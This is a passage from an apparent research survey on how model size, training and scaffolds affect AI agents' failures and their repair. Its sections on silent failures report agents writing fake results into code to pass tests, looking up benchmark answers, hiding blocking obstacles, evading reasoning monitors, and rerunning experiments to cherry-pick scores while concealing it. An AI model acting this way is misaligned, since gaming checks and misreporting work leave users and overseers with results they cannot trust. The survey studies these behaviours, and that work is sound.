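Among very small models, the fit between model and scaffold may matter as much as size. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) ran local models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds. At any one size, the average scores of the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.56 to 0.82. Across the range of sizes, average scores rose by 0.14 to 0.72 in four of the scaffolds. The one that gained least, mini-swe-agent, had started at the bottom because it rejected replies that broke its format rules. It ranked last of the five at 1.9 billion parameters and third at 3.7 billion. A study that used only one of these scaffolds could find a large or a small effect of size, depending on which one it used.

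### Comparing models from one family

Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, such as Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing across families, because models in the same family share much of their data, architecture and post-training.

*ARBOR* (2026) compared reasoning failures in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions. Every type of failure occurred at all three sizes. Larger models had lower rates of unsupported single deductions and most kinds of repetition. Underthinking, which usually means abandoning a line of reasoning too early, did not become rarer, and neither did two types of failure that involve committing to a whole line of reasoning or judging it. Some of these persistent types were associated with wrong answers. The models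 answered questions without using tools, so the results may not apply to agents, but the decline in repetition fits what several agent studies found.

Models in one family can still differ in ways other than size. *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) found that Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The smallest model wrote bare commands of about 73 characters. The three larger models put reasoning before the command in 57%, 97% and 66% of steps, respectively, and the paper concludes that they used up their limited steps on deliberation before they could finish a purchase. The 14-billion-parameter model did this most, so the habit doesn't increase steadily with size.

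Distillation can also vary within a family, since developers may train only the smaller models on a larger one's outputs, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. Researchers also often compress models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits in memory, and *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* acknowledges that its bit width was not the same at every size. If compression harms some combinations of model and scaffold more than others, the damage will look like an effect of size.

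A comparison of model sizes may also mix generations or procedures. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a method for finding the decisive step in short traces was right 47.6% of the time with a 9-billion-parameter model, 42.9% with 14 billion and 45.0% with 27 billion. But the middle model came from an older generation, and the paper attributes the gap on longer traces as much to model family as to size. *HABIT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can infer a user's habits, compared five Qwen3 models but used a revised protocol for the largest one, and says that the comparison doesn't isolate size.

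### Small error rates over many steps

Larger models may fail less often on long tasks mainly because each step is slightly more reliable. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing a task of t steps is then pᵗ. An agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete about 37% of its 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one with 99.9% accuracy would complete about 90%.

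Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column uses s = 50%, rounded up to a whole step:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
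| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even though the gain looks trivial on a single-step test.

The same arithmetic can change a failure profile. Suppose two agents take 100 steps and then check their work. The small model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and the large one 0.1%, and both fail the check in 20% of the runs that reach it. The small model then fails 63% of its runs before the check and 7% at the check, while the large one fails 10% before it and 18% at it. Failures at the check make up about a tenth of the small model's failures and about two thirds of the large one's, even though the two models are equally good at checking.

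### Testing execution without planning

To measure how size affects execution, Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning and knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word and the model had to add its number to a running total. If the first two words were "cloud" (12) and "brain" (−5), the correct totals would be 12 and then 7. The named words supplied the plan and the list supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

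All the models except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet larger models in both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families kept the total right for many more turns. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, although three or four sizes per family are too few to fit a reliable formula. Even the best model, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. If its accuracy were constant, it would be at most about 95.5% per turn, which is hard to reconcile with its almost perfect first turn.

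Accuracy declined during the runs, and Sinha and colleagues investigated why by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When the earlier totals were all correct, larger models were more accurate on turn 100, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as the researchers added more wrong totals, even in the larger models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, so a long series of wrong totals may make another more likely.

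Reasoning before each answer solved the problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training with rewards may make a model less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the history no longer contained the models' earlier reasoning, so they approached each turn afresh.

Reasoning also had a large effect within a single turn. DeepSeek V3 couldn't reliably carry out even four additions without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Comparing a small model that answers directly with a large one that reasons first would therefore overstate the effect of size.

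The task is artificial, and some of the errors were formatting errors. For example, Qwen3 8B sometimes wrote out the whole sum instead of just the answer, which counted as a mistake. Still, the experiment is good evidence that size improves reliability even when a small model can do every individual step.

### When steps are not independent

Agents can recover from mistakes, as the model did after the failed lookup in the coat run. A run with a wrong step may therefore still succeed, so the simple formula will underestimate the success rate.

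The formula is also inaccurate when tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent has 100% accuracy per step on half its tasks and 98% on the rest, its average is 99%. The formula then gives a completion rate of about 37% for 100-step tasks, but the agent completes about 57% because it never fails on the easy half.

Errors that persist have the opposite effect. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes agents that make an early mistake, such as leaving out a filter in a database query, and then build on the result as if it were correct, so their later work can be consistent but wrong. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on research questions, 33% in a web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough, because it is often a matter of judgement whether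 a step is wrong.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured how one error carries forward. Qwen3 models processed a ledger of 400 records, numbering each one, adding two figures and flagging records they had already seen. When Serval raised one of the 8-billion-parameter model's record numbers by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

Size helped with some parts of this task more than others. At each step after step 173, the 8-billion-parameter model was about 28 times as likely as the 32-billion-parameter model to make its first error in recognising duplicates. The 4-billion-parameter model misnumbered records in 14 of 20 runs, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in none, and the 32-billion-parameter model in two. The smallest model was a separate release without a thinking mode, so its result may reflect different training.

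Serval originally gave each line of output a single label, with numbering errors taking priority over addition errors. Once the numbering went wrong, every later line counted as a numbering error, which hid any addition errors on those lines. Scoring the numbering and the addition separately fixed this. The same problem could affect any study that uses single labels to compare how long different models keep working correctly.

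### Do larger models make less consistent errors?

An agent that makes the same mistake every time needs a different remedy from one that fails on some attempts and succeeds on others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the balance between these changes with size and difficulty. They sampled each model at least 30 times on the same question or task and split its error into two parts:

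error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, based on the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much results scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake.

In their coding experiment, each software test gives a 1 if the agent's code passes and a 0 if it fails. For a single test, the calculation looks like this:

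| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues studied size mainly with multiple-choice questions, which they grouped by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group. Incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the rise noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, while Llama 3 didn't show the rise. In a separate experiment, small networks that imitated an optimisation program became more incoherent as they grew, because bias fell faster than variance.

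The length of an attempt had a clearer effect on incoherence than the size of the model. Incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning and, in coding tasks, with the number of actions. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent than shorter ones, though their accuracy was similar.

The coding table shows a problem with using this measure to compare models of different sizes. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is p. When a model improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although its results vary less. Incoherence is a proportion, so like a failure share, it can rise just because the rest of the total has fallen.

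*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine has an incoherence of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once has an incoherence of only 0.125. Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. This is strong evidence that the larger models were not more erratic overall.

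*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, makes the related objection that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. It also argues that the results on size are mixed at best, since Gemma 3's incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts that the definition treats such a broken model as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls the relationship between size and incoherence complex, but replies that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. Those two were the small networks and a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The third setting, which had mixed results, was the only one that compared existing language models by parameter count.

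Sohl-Dickstein calls the effect of task length "extremely robust", and the problem with the measure is less of a threat to this result. Models were less accurate on the questions that needed longer reasoning, which would tend to lower their incoherence, but their incoherence rose. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another explanation, that some questions may have plausible long arguments for several answers but a plausible short argument for only one. Longer reasoning on those questions would then produce more varied answers in any model. Either way, a study that gives longer tasks to larger models could mistake an effect of length for one of size.

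### Changing the training but not the size

Training a model for tool use without changing its size shows which failures size alone can't explain. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) trained Bulgarian models of 2.6, 9 and 27 billion parameters this way. The smallest model failed to make a needed call in 60 of 120 test cases before the training and in 12 afterwards. The 9-billion-parameter model made unneeded calls in 14 cases before the training and in none afterwards. Wrong parameters in tool calls became the most common remaining error.

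*Feedback That Backfires* reports that in 18% of their actions, agents wrote ordinary text where they should have made a call, and describes this as a limit on what a model with half a billion parameters can do. The Bulgarian result shows that training can remove most missing calls at 2.6 billion parameters, but whether it would do the same at half a billion is an open question.

*From Language to Action in Arabic* (2026) reports an even larger change after training a model on Arabic tool calls:

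| Result | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unreadable call | 80.7% | 0.8% |
| Invented tool | 0.04% | 24.7% |
| Wrong tool | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| Wrong arguments | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| Correct | 0.3% | 20.3% |

The model was the same size before and after training, although the results could easily be mistaken for a comparison between a small model that can't operate its tools and a large one that makes poor decisions. The rise in wrong-tool errors doesn't mean that training made the model worse at choosing tools. Before training, software could read few of the model's calls, so few wrong choices could be counted.

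Training method also affects which errors a model makes. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (2026) found that training a model to imitate examples substantially increased the number of wrong tool choices, while reinforcement learning reduced every type of error. Two models of the same size could therefore have different failure profiles just because their developers trained them differently.

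### Changing the scaffold but not the model

Some failures become less common even when the model's weights stay the same. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) changed the names in tool descriptions to ones that were more likely to have appeared in Llama 3.1 8B's training data. The model then chose nonexistent tools 80% less often. It also confused similar tools 24% less often and picked unrelated ones 19% less often, so unfamiliar names probably contributed to those errors too.

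*Meta-Tool* (2026) gave small models worked examples and restricted their output to valid formats. Format errors accounted for none of the 18 remaining failures on database queries and 4 of 34 on web tasks, but all 31 on a third benchmark and 16 of 23 on a fourth. The paper says the method fully solved the format problem on the first two benchmarks, but it clearly did not solve it on the other two.

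Fixing mechanical errors may not make many more runs succeed. *Three Roles, One Model* had one small model play several roles in an improved scaffold, and reasoning and planning errors rose from 26.4% to 34.2% of failures. The paper attributes this to mechanical failures having previously hidden the model's weak reasoning. The number of failed tasks fell only from 163 to 158, so reasoning and planning failures rose from about 43 to 54. Most of the tasks that no longer failed mechanically seem to have failed for another reason.

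Serval also tested a simple repair, a reminder of the last correct number. With irrelevant text before each record, the 8-billion-parameter model's numbering went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When the reminder followed that text, it never went wrong. With neutral text of the same length instead, 19 of 20 runs had errors. The reminder was always right because Serval's software had the true number, which a scaffold for a real task might not have.

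### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied parameter count alone while comparing the failures of agents. An experiment that did could work like this:

1. **Train one family from scratch.** Choose five sizes from 1 to 100 billion parameters, with the same data and post-training. Use no distillation, or the same teacher for every size. Train some of the smaller models twice to see how much two models from one recipe differ by chance.
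2. **Match the settings.** Give every model the same context window and bit width. Test each one with and without reasoning.
3. **Use the same tasks and scaffold.** Then repeat the test in a second scaffold, in case the first suits some sizes better.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Attempt each task several times, with limits that few runs reach.
5. **Label the failures blind.** Remove the model names, mix the traces, and check a sample of the labels for every size. Labellers may still guess which traces come from small models, but they will have less opportunity to apply their expectations.

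"The same training" could mean training on equal data or with equal computation. A large model needs more computation for each token, so it uses more computation in total if the data is equal and sees less data if the computation is equal. Comparing models trained on equal data tests what happens when a developer adds parameters and keeps the rest of the recipe the same. Comparing models trained with equal computation is closer to the choice facing a developer with a fixed budget.

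To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in one failure rate from 15% to 10% at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 680 independent runs of each model. With five sizes, two scaffolds and two reasoning settings, that is 13,600 runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used 60,000, so the runs are feasible. Training the models would probably be the main expense.

A cheaper experiment would give every size in an existing model family the same additional training in tool use, much as the Bulgarian study did with three sizes. If the small models stopped omitting tool calls and matched the large ones, a lack of suitable training would explain most of the original gap. If a gap remained, size would be a more plausible cause, although differences in the models' earlier training could still contribute.

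## Are the failures of larger models harder to notice?

In the coat run, nothing warned the shop that the order was wrong. The tool returned "updated", the agent stopped normally, and the customer received a confident message. If the software had crashed, someone would probably have looked at the order before the warehouse packed it. A failure is visible if the run gives a sign of trouble, such as a crash, a rejected call or a step limit. It is silent if the run ends normally with a plausible but wrong result, or with a report that omits an obstacle or overstates what the agent achieved.

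Taxonomies based on how runs end, like AgentBench's, put silent failures under "completed" along with the successes. Checking the final answer catches some of them. Here are four ways the parcel run could have gone:

| What happened | What the customer sees | What a check of the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached its step limit | No price | Failure |
| The agent gave the price for Sweden | A plausible price | Failure |
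| The agent guessed, and guessed right | The right price | Success |
| The calculator was down, and the agent used the table without saying so | The right price | Success |

The last two runs pass the check, so strictly speaking they are not failures. But the agent worked in a way a shop wouldn't want, which is visible only in the trace.

Whether silent failures increase as models improve depends on the denominator. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks:

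| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct results | 50 | 80 |
| Visible failures | 40 | 8 |
| Silent failures | 10 | 12 |
| Silent share of all failures | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong results among those delivered | 10/60 = 17% | 12/92 = 13% |

The large model's failures are typically much harder to notice than the small model's, but the results it delivers are more likely to be right. The danger is that people who rarely see it crash may stop checking its results.

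### Wrong answers instead of refusals

A model that declines to answer also fails visibly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied how this behavior changed as developers scaled models up and trained them to follow instructions. The newer models were more accurate, but OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reports that a larger fraction of their failures were wrong answers rather than refusals to answer.

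That fraction can rise without any increase in the number of wrong answers. However, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, describes models giving plausible wrong answers to questions they would previously have avoided, which would also raise the number of wrong answers.

In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert argues that human supervision won't solve the problem of unreliable answers, because people trust models too much and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty.

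The study tested models on answering questions, not on acting as agents. An agent gets error messages and tool results that could alert it to a mistake, but it can also do damage before it declines to continue. The study also did not isolate the effect of parameter count, since the larger models were trained with more data and computation, and many had extra training with human feedback. That training could itself make a model less willing to decline.

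Later evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B, still attempted questions beyond their ability. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens. Some newer agents have had the opposite problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AssistantBench, a web-research test with instructions not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information, because it was not confident that the information was sufficient. How often a model declines evidently depends on its instructions as well as its size.

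### What log analysis found behind the scores

Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. They then analysed 1,634 traces from AssistantBench and two tests of scientific programming, SciCode and CORE-Bench. For this they used Docent, which uses language models to search traces for behaviour that a researcher has described.

Some of the successes were undeserved, though a success score would make them look like ability. On AssistantBench, some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On the programming tests, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass.

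The scores also did not distinguish between kinds of failure. A web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. On flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong card. In more than 60% of failed tasks on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction, so some of these agents may have been able to solve the underlying problem.

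Visible errors were a poor guide to which runs had failed. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call, including the successful runs. A monitor that flagged every failed call would therefore flag almost every run on these benchmarks, and it would miss errors that don't cause a failed call, such as an agent paying with the wrong card. Agents that explicitly checked their results, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of that difference may arise because easier tasks leave more room for checking.

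The traces also revealed faults in the tests. AssistantBench asks an agent to return a blank answer when it can't find the information, but the scaffold gave a conflicting instruction, so some agents explained why they were declining. The benchmark scored these explanations as wrong answers. In TAU-bench, a customer-service test, one scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the results.

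To validate Docent, they read a sample of the traces it had flagged, which doesn't show how many silent failures it missed.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-designed benchmark needs this reading, because even rigorous evaluators can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The eight cases of looked-up answers support this view. Blocking the websites would have prevented them, but it wouldn't have stopped agents from writing results into the code.

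The log analysis shows that silent failures occur in strong agents. It doesn't show whether they become more common with size, because it doesn't compare small models with large ones, and most of the nine models have no published size.

### Unmentioned obstacles

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one for everyday work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

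An omission like this can be worse for a user than a visible failure. If an agent stops because a file is missing, the user can supply it, but if the agent makes an assumption instead and delivers a finished report, the user has no reason to look for the file.

Tests may also underestimate the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test could report its obstacles more fully there than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he treats similar scores as a sign of decline.

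This case doesn't isolate size, because OpenAI doesn't publish the models' parameter counts. The details suggest other factors matter. The omissions increased in both models, not just the more capable one. OpenAI also substantially reduced them by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, without changing the models' weights.

### Overstated research results

The research group Epoch AI found a different kind of silent failure when it asked agents to invent a training method for language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and a strong baseline to beat. It compared their results with a recent method that people had invented and neither model had seen.

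On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method didn't help. Both models inflated the improvements they reported by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best results. Their reasoning shows they knew this would raise the scores artificially, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all.

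Repeating a training run and reporting only the best score can make a useless method look good, because results vary by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points above it. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell this difference from a real gain.

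The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so someone checking each sentence against the facts might have found nothing wrong. The researchers had to examine the experiments themselves, which takes up much of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

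Newer models showed similar behaviour. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised during training, and never mentioned the source. Owen and Bye leave open whether Fable and Sol intended to cheat, were confused or acted incoherently.

All this evidence comes from one research task and a few models of unpublished size, so it can't isolate the effect of size either. Epoch AI also didn't test a small model. A small model that couldn't write working training code would have failed visibly, but size alone may not explain that difference in ability. Models of similar ability may also differ in how often they cheat. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had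 tested in the same environment.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

People often use one model to catch another's mistakes, but this works less well if the two tend to be wrong about the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) develops a measure of this similarity. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies.

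Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. This trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

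The researchers grouped the models by accuracy, not parameter count, so this result is about ability. It also comes from multiple-choice questions, and two agents with similar gaps in their knowledge could still fail in different ways if one checks a database and the other doesn't.

In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 41%.

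The bias remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, but it was weaker in larger judges. The remaining correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge and 0.42 with Qwen2.5 72B. It was 0.65 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.45 with Llama 3.1 70B.

A model judge may therefore undercount silent failures most in the models that resemble it. Adding a second judge may not help much. If two judges each miss 30% of silent failures independently, together they miss only 9%, but if they miss the same failures, the total stays at 30%. A judge that can run the code or query the database is less prone to this problem because it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge.

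### Size, ability and training

The study of Arabic tool calls in the previous section shows that training can replace visible failures with less visible ones without a change in model size. Unreadable calls almost disappeared, while calls with the wrong tool or wrong arguments became much more common. Software rejects an unreadable call immediately, but a valid call to the wrong tool may return a plausible result.

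*MM-ToolSandBox* provides the closest evidence on size. Its "factual errors", such as a calendar entry with the wrong date, are mostly silent, and they made up a larger share of failures for the larger of two Qwen 3.5 models. But when the models completed the main action, the larger one's results were more trustworthy. The two models may differ in training as well as size.

Neither comparison measures whether people notice the errors. To test this directly, researchers could give reviewers finished work from several sizes of one model family, without saying which model produced it, and record the fraction of wrong results the reviewers catch at each size. The work would have to include correct results too, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

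## Does knowing a model's failures help to choose or improve an agent?

Roig argues that companies often need to understand an agent's failures more than they need to know its success rate, because understanding the failures can lead to a fix. This claim is testable. A taxonomy is useful if knowing an agent's failure profile lets people predict which remedy will work, or how the agent will do on new tasks, better than they could from its score alone.

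In some taxonomies, a failure's category indicates how to fix it. Cemri and colleagues generate taxonomies automatically, and the three main groups in these correspond to repairing the scaffold, changing an agent's role and supplying knowledge about the task. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) sorts 12 experimental changes to an agent's modules into five classes and reports that the classes predict how much work a repair takes. Broken connections between working parts took minutes or hours to fix, while missing functions would have needed a new implementation. But the classes seem to come from the same 12 cases, so they have not yet been used to predict a repair in advance.

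### AgentDebug

*AgentDebug* uses a taxonomy of failures to help agents recover from them. Its AgentErrorTaxonomy covers memory, reflection (the agent's assessment of its own progress), planning, action and system-level problems. The researchers also annotated failed traces from three benchmarks. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 of these traces came from a simulated household, 50 from research questions and 50 from a simulated web shop.

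The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the failed trace with the taxonomy and looks for the root cause.
2. It turns the diagnosis into corrective feedback. For the coat run, this might be "You changed the raincoat. Check the name of the item before changing an order."
3. The agent attempts the task again with this feedback.

On the annotated traces, AgentDebug's accuracy was 24% higher than the strongest baseline's for getting the whole diagnosis right and 17% higher for finding the right step. Its feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%.

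Qi and colleagues later tested AgentDebug's detector against newer models that simply received the trace and an instruction to find the decisive step. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of these models on average:

| Traces | AgentDebug's detector | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted directly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulated household | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| Research questions | 36.0% | 30.6% |
| Web shop | 20.0% | 32.0% |
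| Customer service (new traces) | 26.0% | 52.5% |

The detector had no clear advantage on its own benchmark and did much worse on the customer-service traces. Qi and colleagues were testing a rival method, and the result may depend on which model runs the detector. Still, at this accuracy most of the feedback would be about a step other than the annotated one, so some agents may have recovered only because they tried again.

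A follow-up provides some evidence against that explanation. In *AgentDebugX*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues repaired 13 of 73 failed research tasks with one rerun, while three self-correction methods each repaired 4 to 6. But if the results are treated as independent, the gap between 13 and 6 could be due to chance.

### Do the categories matter, or only the second attempt?

A fair test uses the same agent, task and budget for every method and varies only the feedback, as *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) does. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) also gave some agents feedback meant for a failure other than their own.

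A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifted and stacked cubes. After each failure, a set of rules chose one of 14 labels, and each label had a fixed instruction, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The simulator then reset the scene and the model wrote a new program, with up to five retries. All the methods started from the same 252 failures:

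| Feedback before a retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---:|
| None | 68.3% |
| Instructions for the failure that occurred | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed instruction set per task | 86.1% |

Retrying accounted for most of the recoveries. Instructions added about 17 percentage points, but matching them to the failure had no detectable effect. The 95% interval for the effect of matching is −6.3 to +4.8 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

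Labelling past failures could still help a developer write good instructions, even if labelling each new failure doesn't help. Aphale and Singh chose the fixed instructions by finding the most frequent failure on each task in a separate development set, among those with suitable guidance. In another experiment, a prompt with the fixed instructions raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the prompt's general wording also changed.

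A remedy can also do harm on tasks other than those it was written for. The instruction for a failed grasp told the robot to hold the object at its centre, but one task required it to hold a nut by the rim. The recovery rate on that task was 82.5% with the instructions and 97.5% without them. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, retries solved the same 52 of 55 failed stacking tasks with and without instructions, so a remedy could have helped on only three more.

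Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found that diagnosis helped more on web tasks. They collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems and classified them using four categories adapted from MAST. Restarting the task up to three times repaired 6.9% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its answer repaired 4.3%, and adding a critic repaired 3.7%, so general feedback was no better than restarting.

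Their own method detected a suspicious step, restored the run to that point and gave the agent an instruction based on the category of the problem. A single intervention repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step. The experiment changed both the location and the instruction, so it can't show how much the category contributed. A further experiment could test this by intervening at the same suspicious step with the instruction for a different category.

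Some apparent repairs were due to luck. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful cases three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In one case counted as repaired, the system gave the accepted answer to a question about snow in Chicago but said it had relied on general historical patterns instead of the required data.

Matching advice to the failure may matter more when an agent faces many kinds of problem. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stored lessons from past failures and retrieved those that matched the current one. Showing the agent every lesson lowered performance, because lessons misled the agent when the failure they addressed was absent. This fits the nut-insertion result. Aphale and Singh's other tasks were short and similar, so advice for one failure probably helped with most of the others.

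The agent also has to follow the advice. *Wink* (2026) studied corrections given to coding agents while they worked. In 37% of a sample of runs that did not recover, the agent had ignored the correction.

### Remedies for one kind of failure

Constrained decoding prevents malformed tool calls by blocking any token that would break the required format. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested it on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It raised the share of outputs with a valid structure from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%. Some outputs still had the wrong content, particularly in tasks that required several function calls.

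In this case, the failure category predicts the remedy almost perfectly, but not how many more tasks will succeed. *Brief Is Better* (2026) forced models to choose from a list of real functions, which stopped them from inventing function names. In one setting, a 7-billion-parameter model still failed 36.5% of the time, always because of wrong or malformed arguments. The remedy may have caused some of these errors, because the software inserted the function name as fixed text and the model sometimes continued it badly. Accuracy was substantially better when the model named a function before reasoning about the call.

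Constraints can also make it harder for an agent to refrain from calling a tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) gives the example of a system that always calls a tool and so consults a weather service about a legal question. A developer who measured only malformed calls would miss this new failure.

Added checks can catch errors that a format constraint can't. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) used programs to recalculate totals from the tool results, confirm that the agent had made the required calls and test whether each result had a possible form. When a check failed, the agent saw which one and tried again. The success rate over 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, and the checks didn't make any correct run fail. They didn't help when the tool was faulty, because a retry returned the same bad result. A classification that separates agent failures from tool failures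 would predict this difference.

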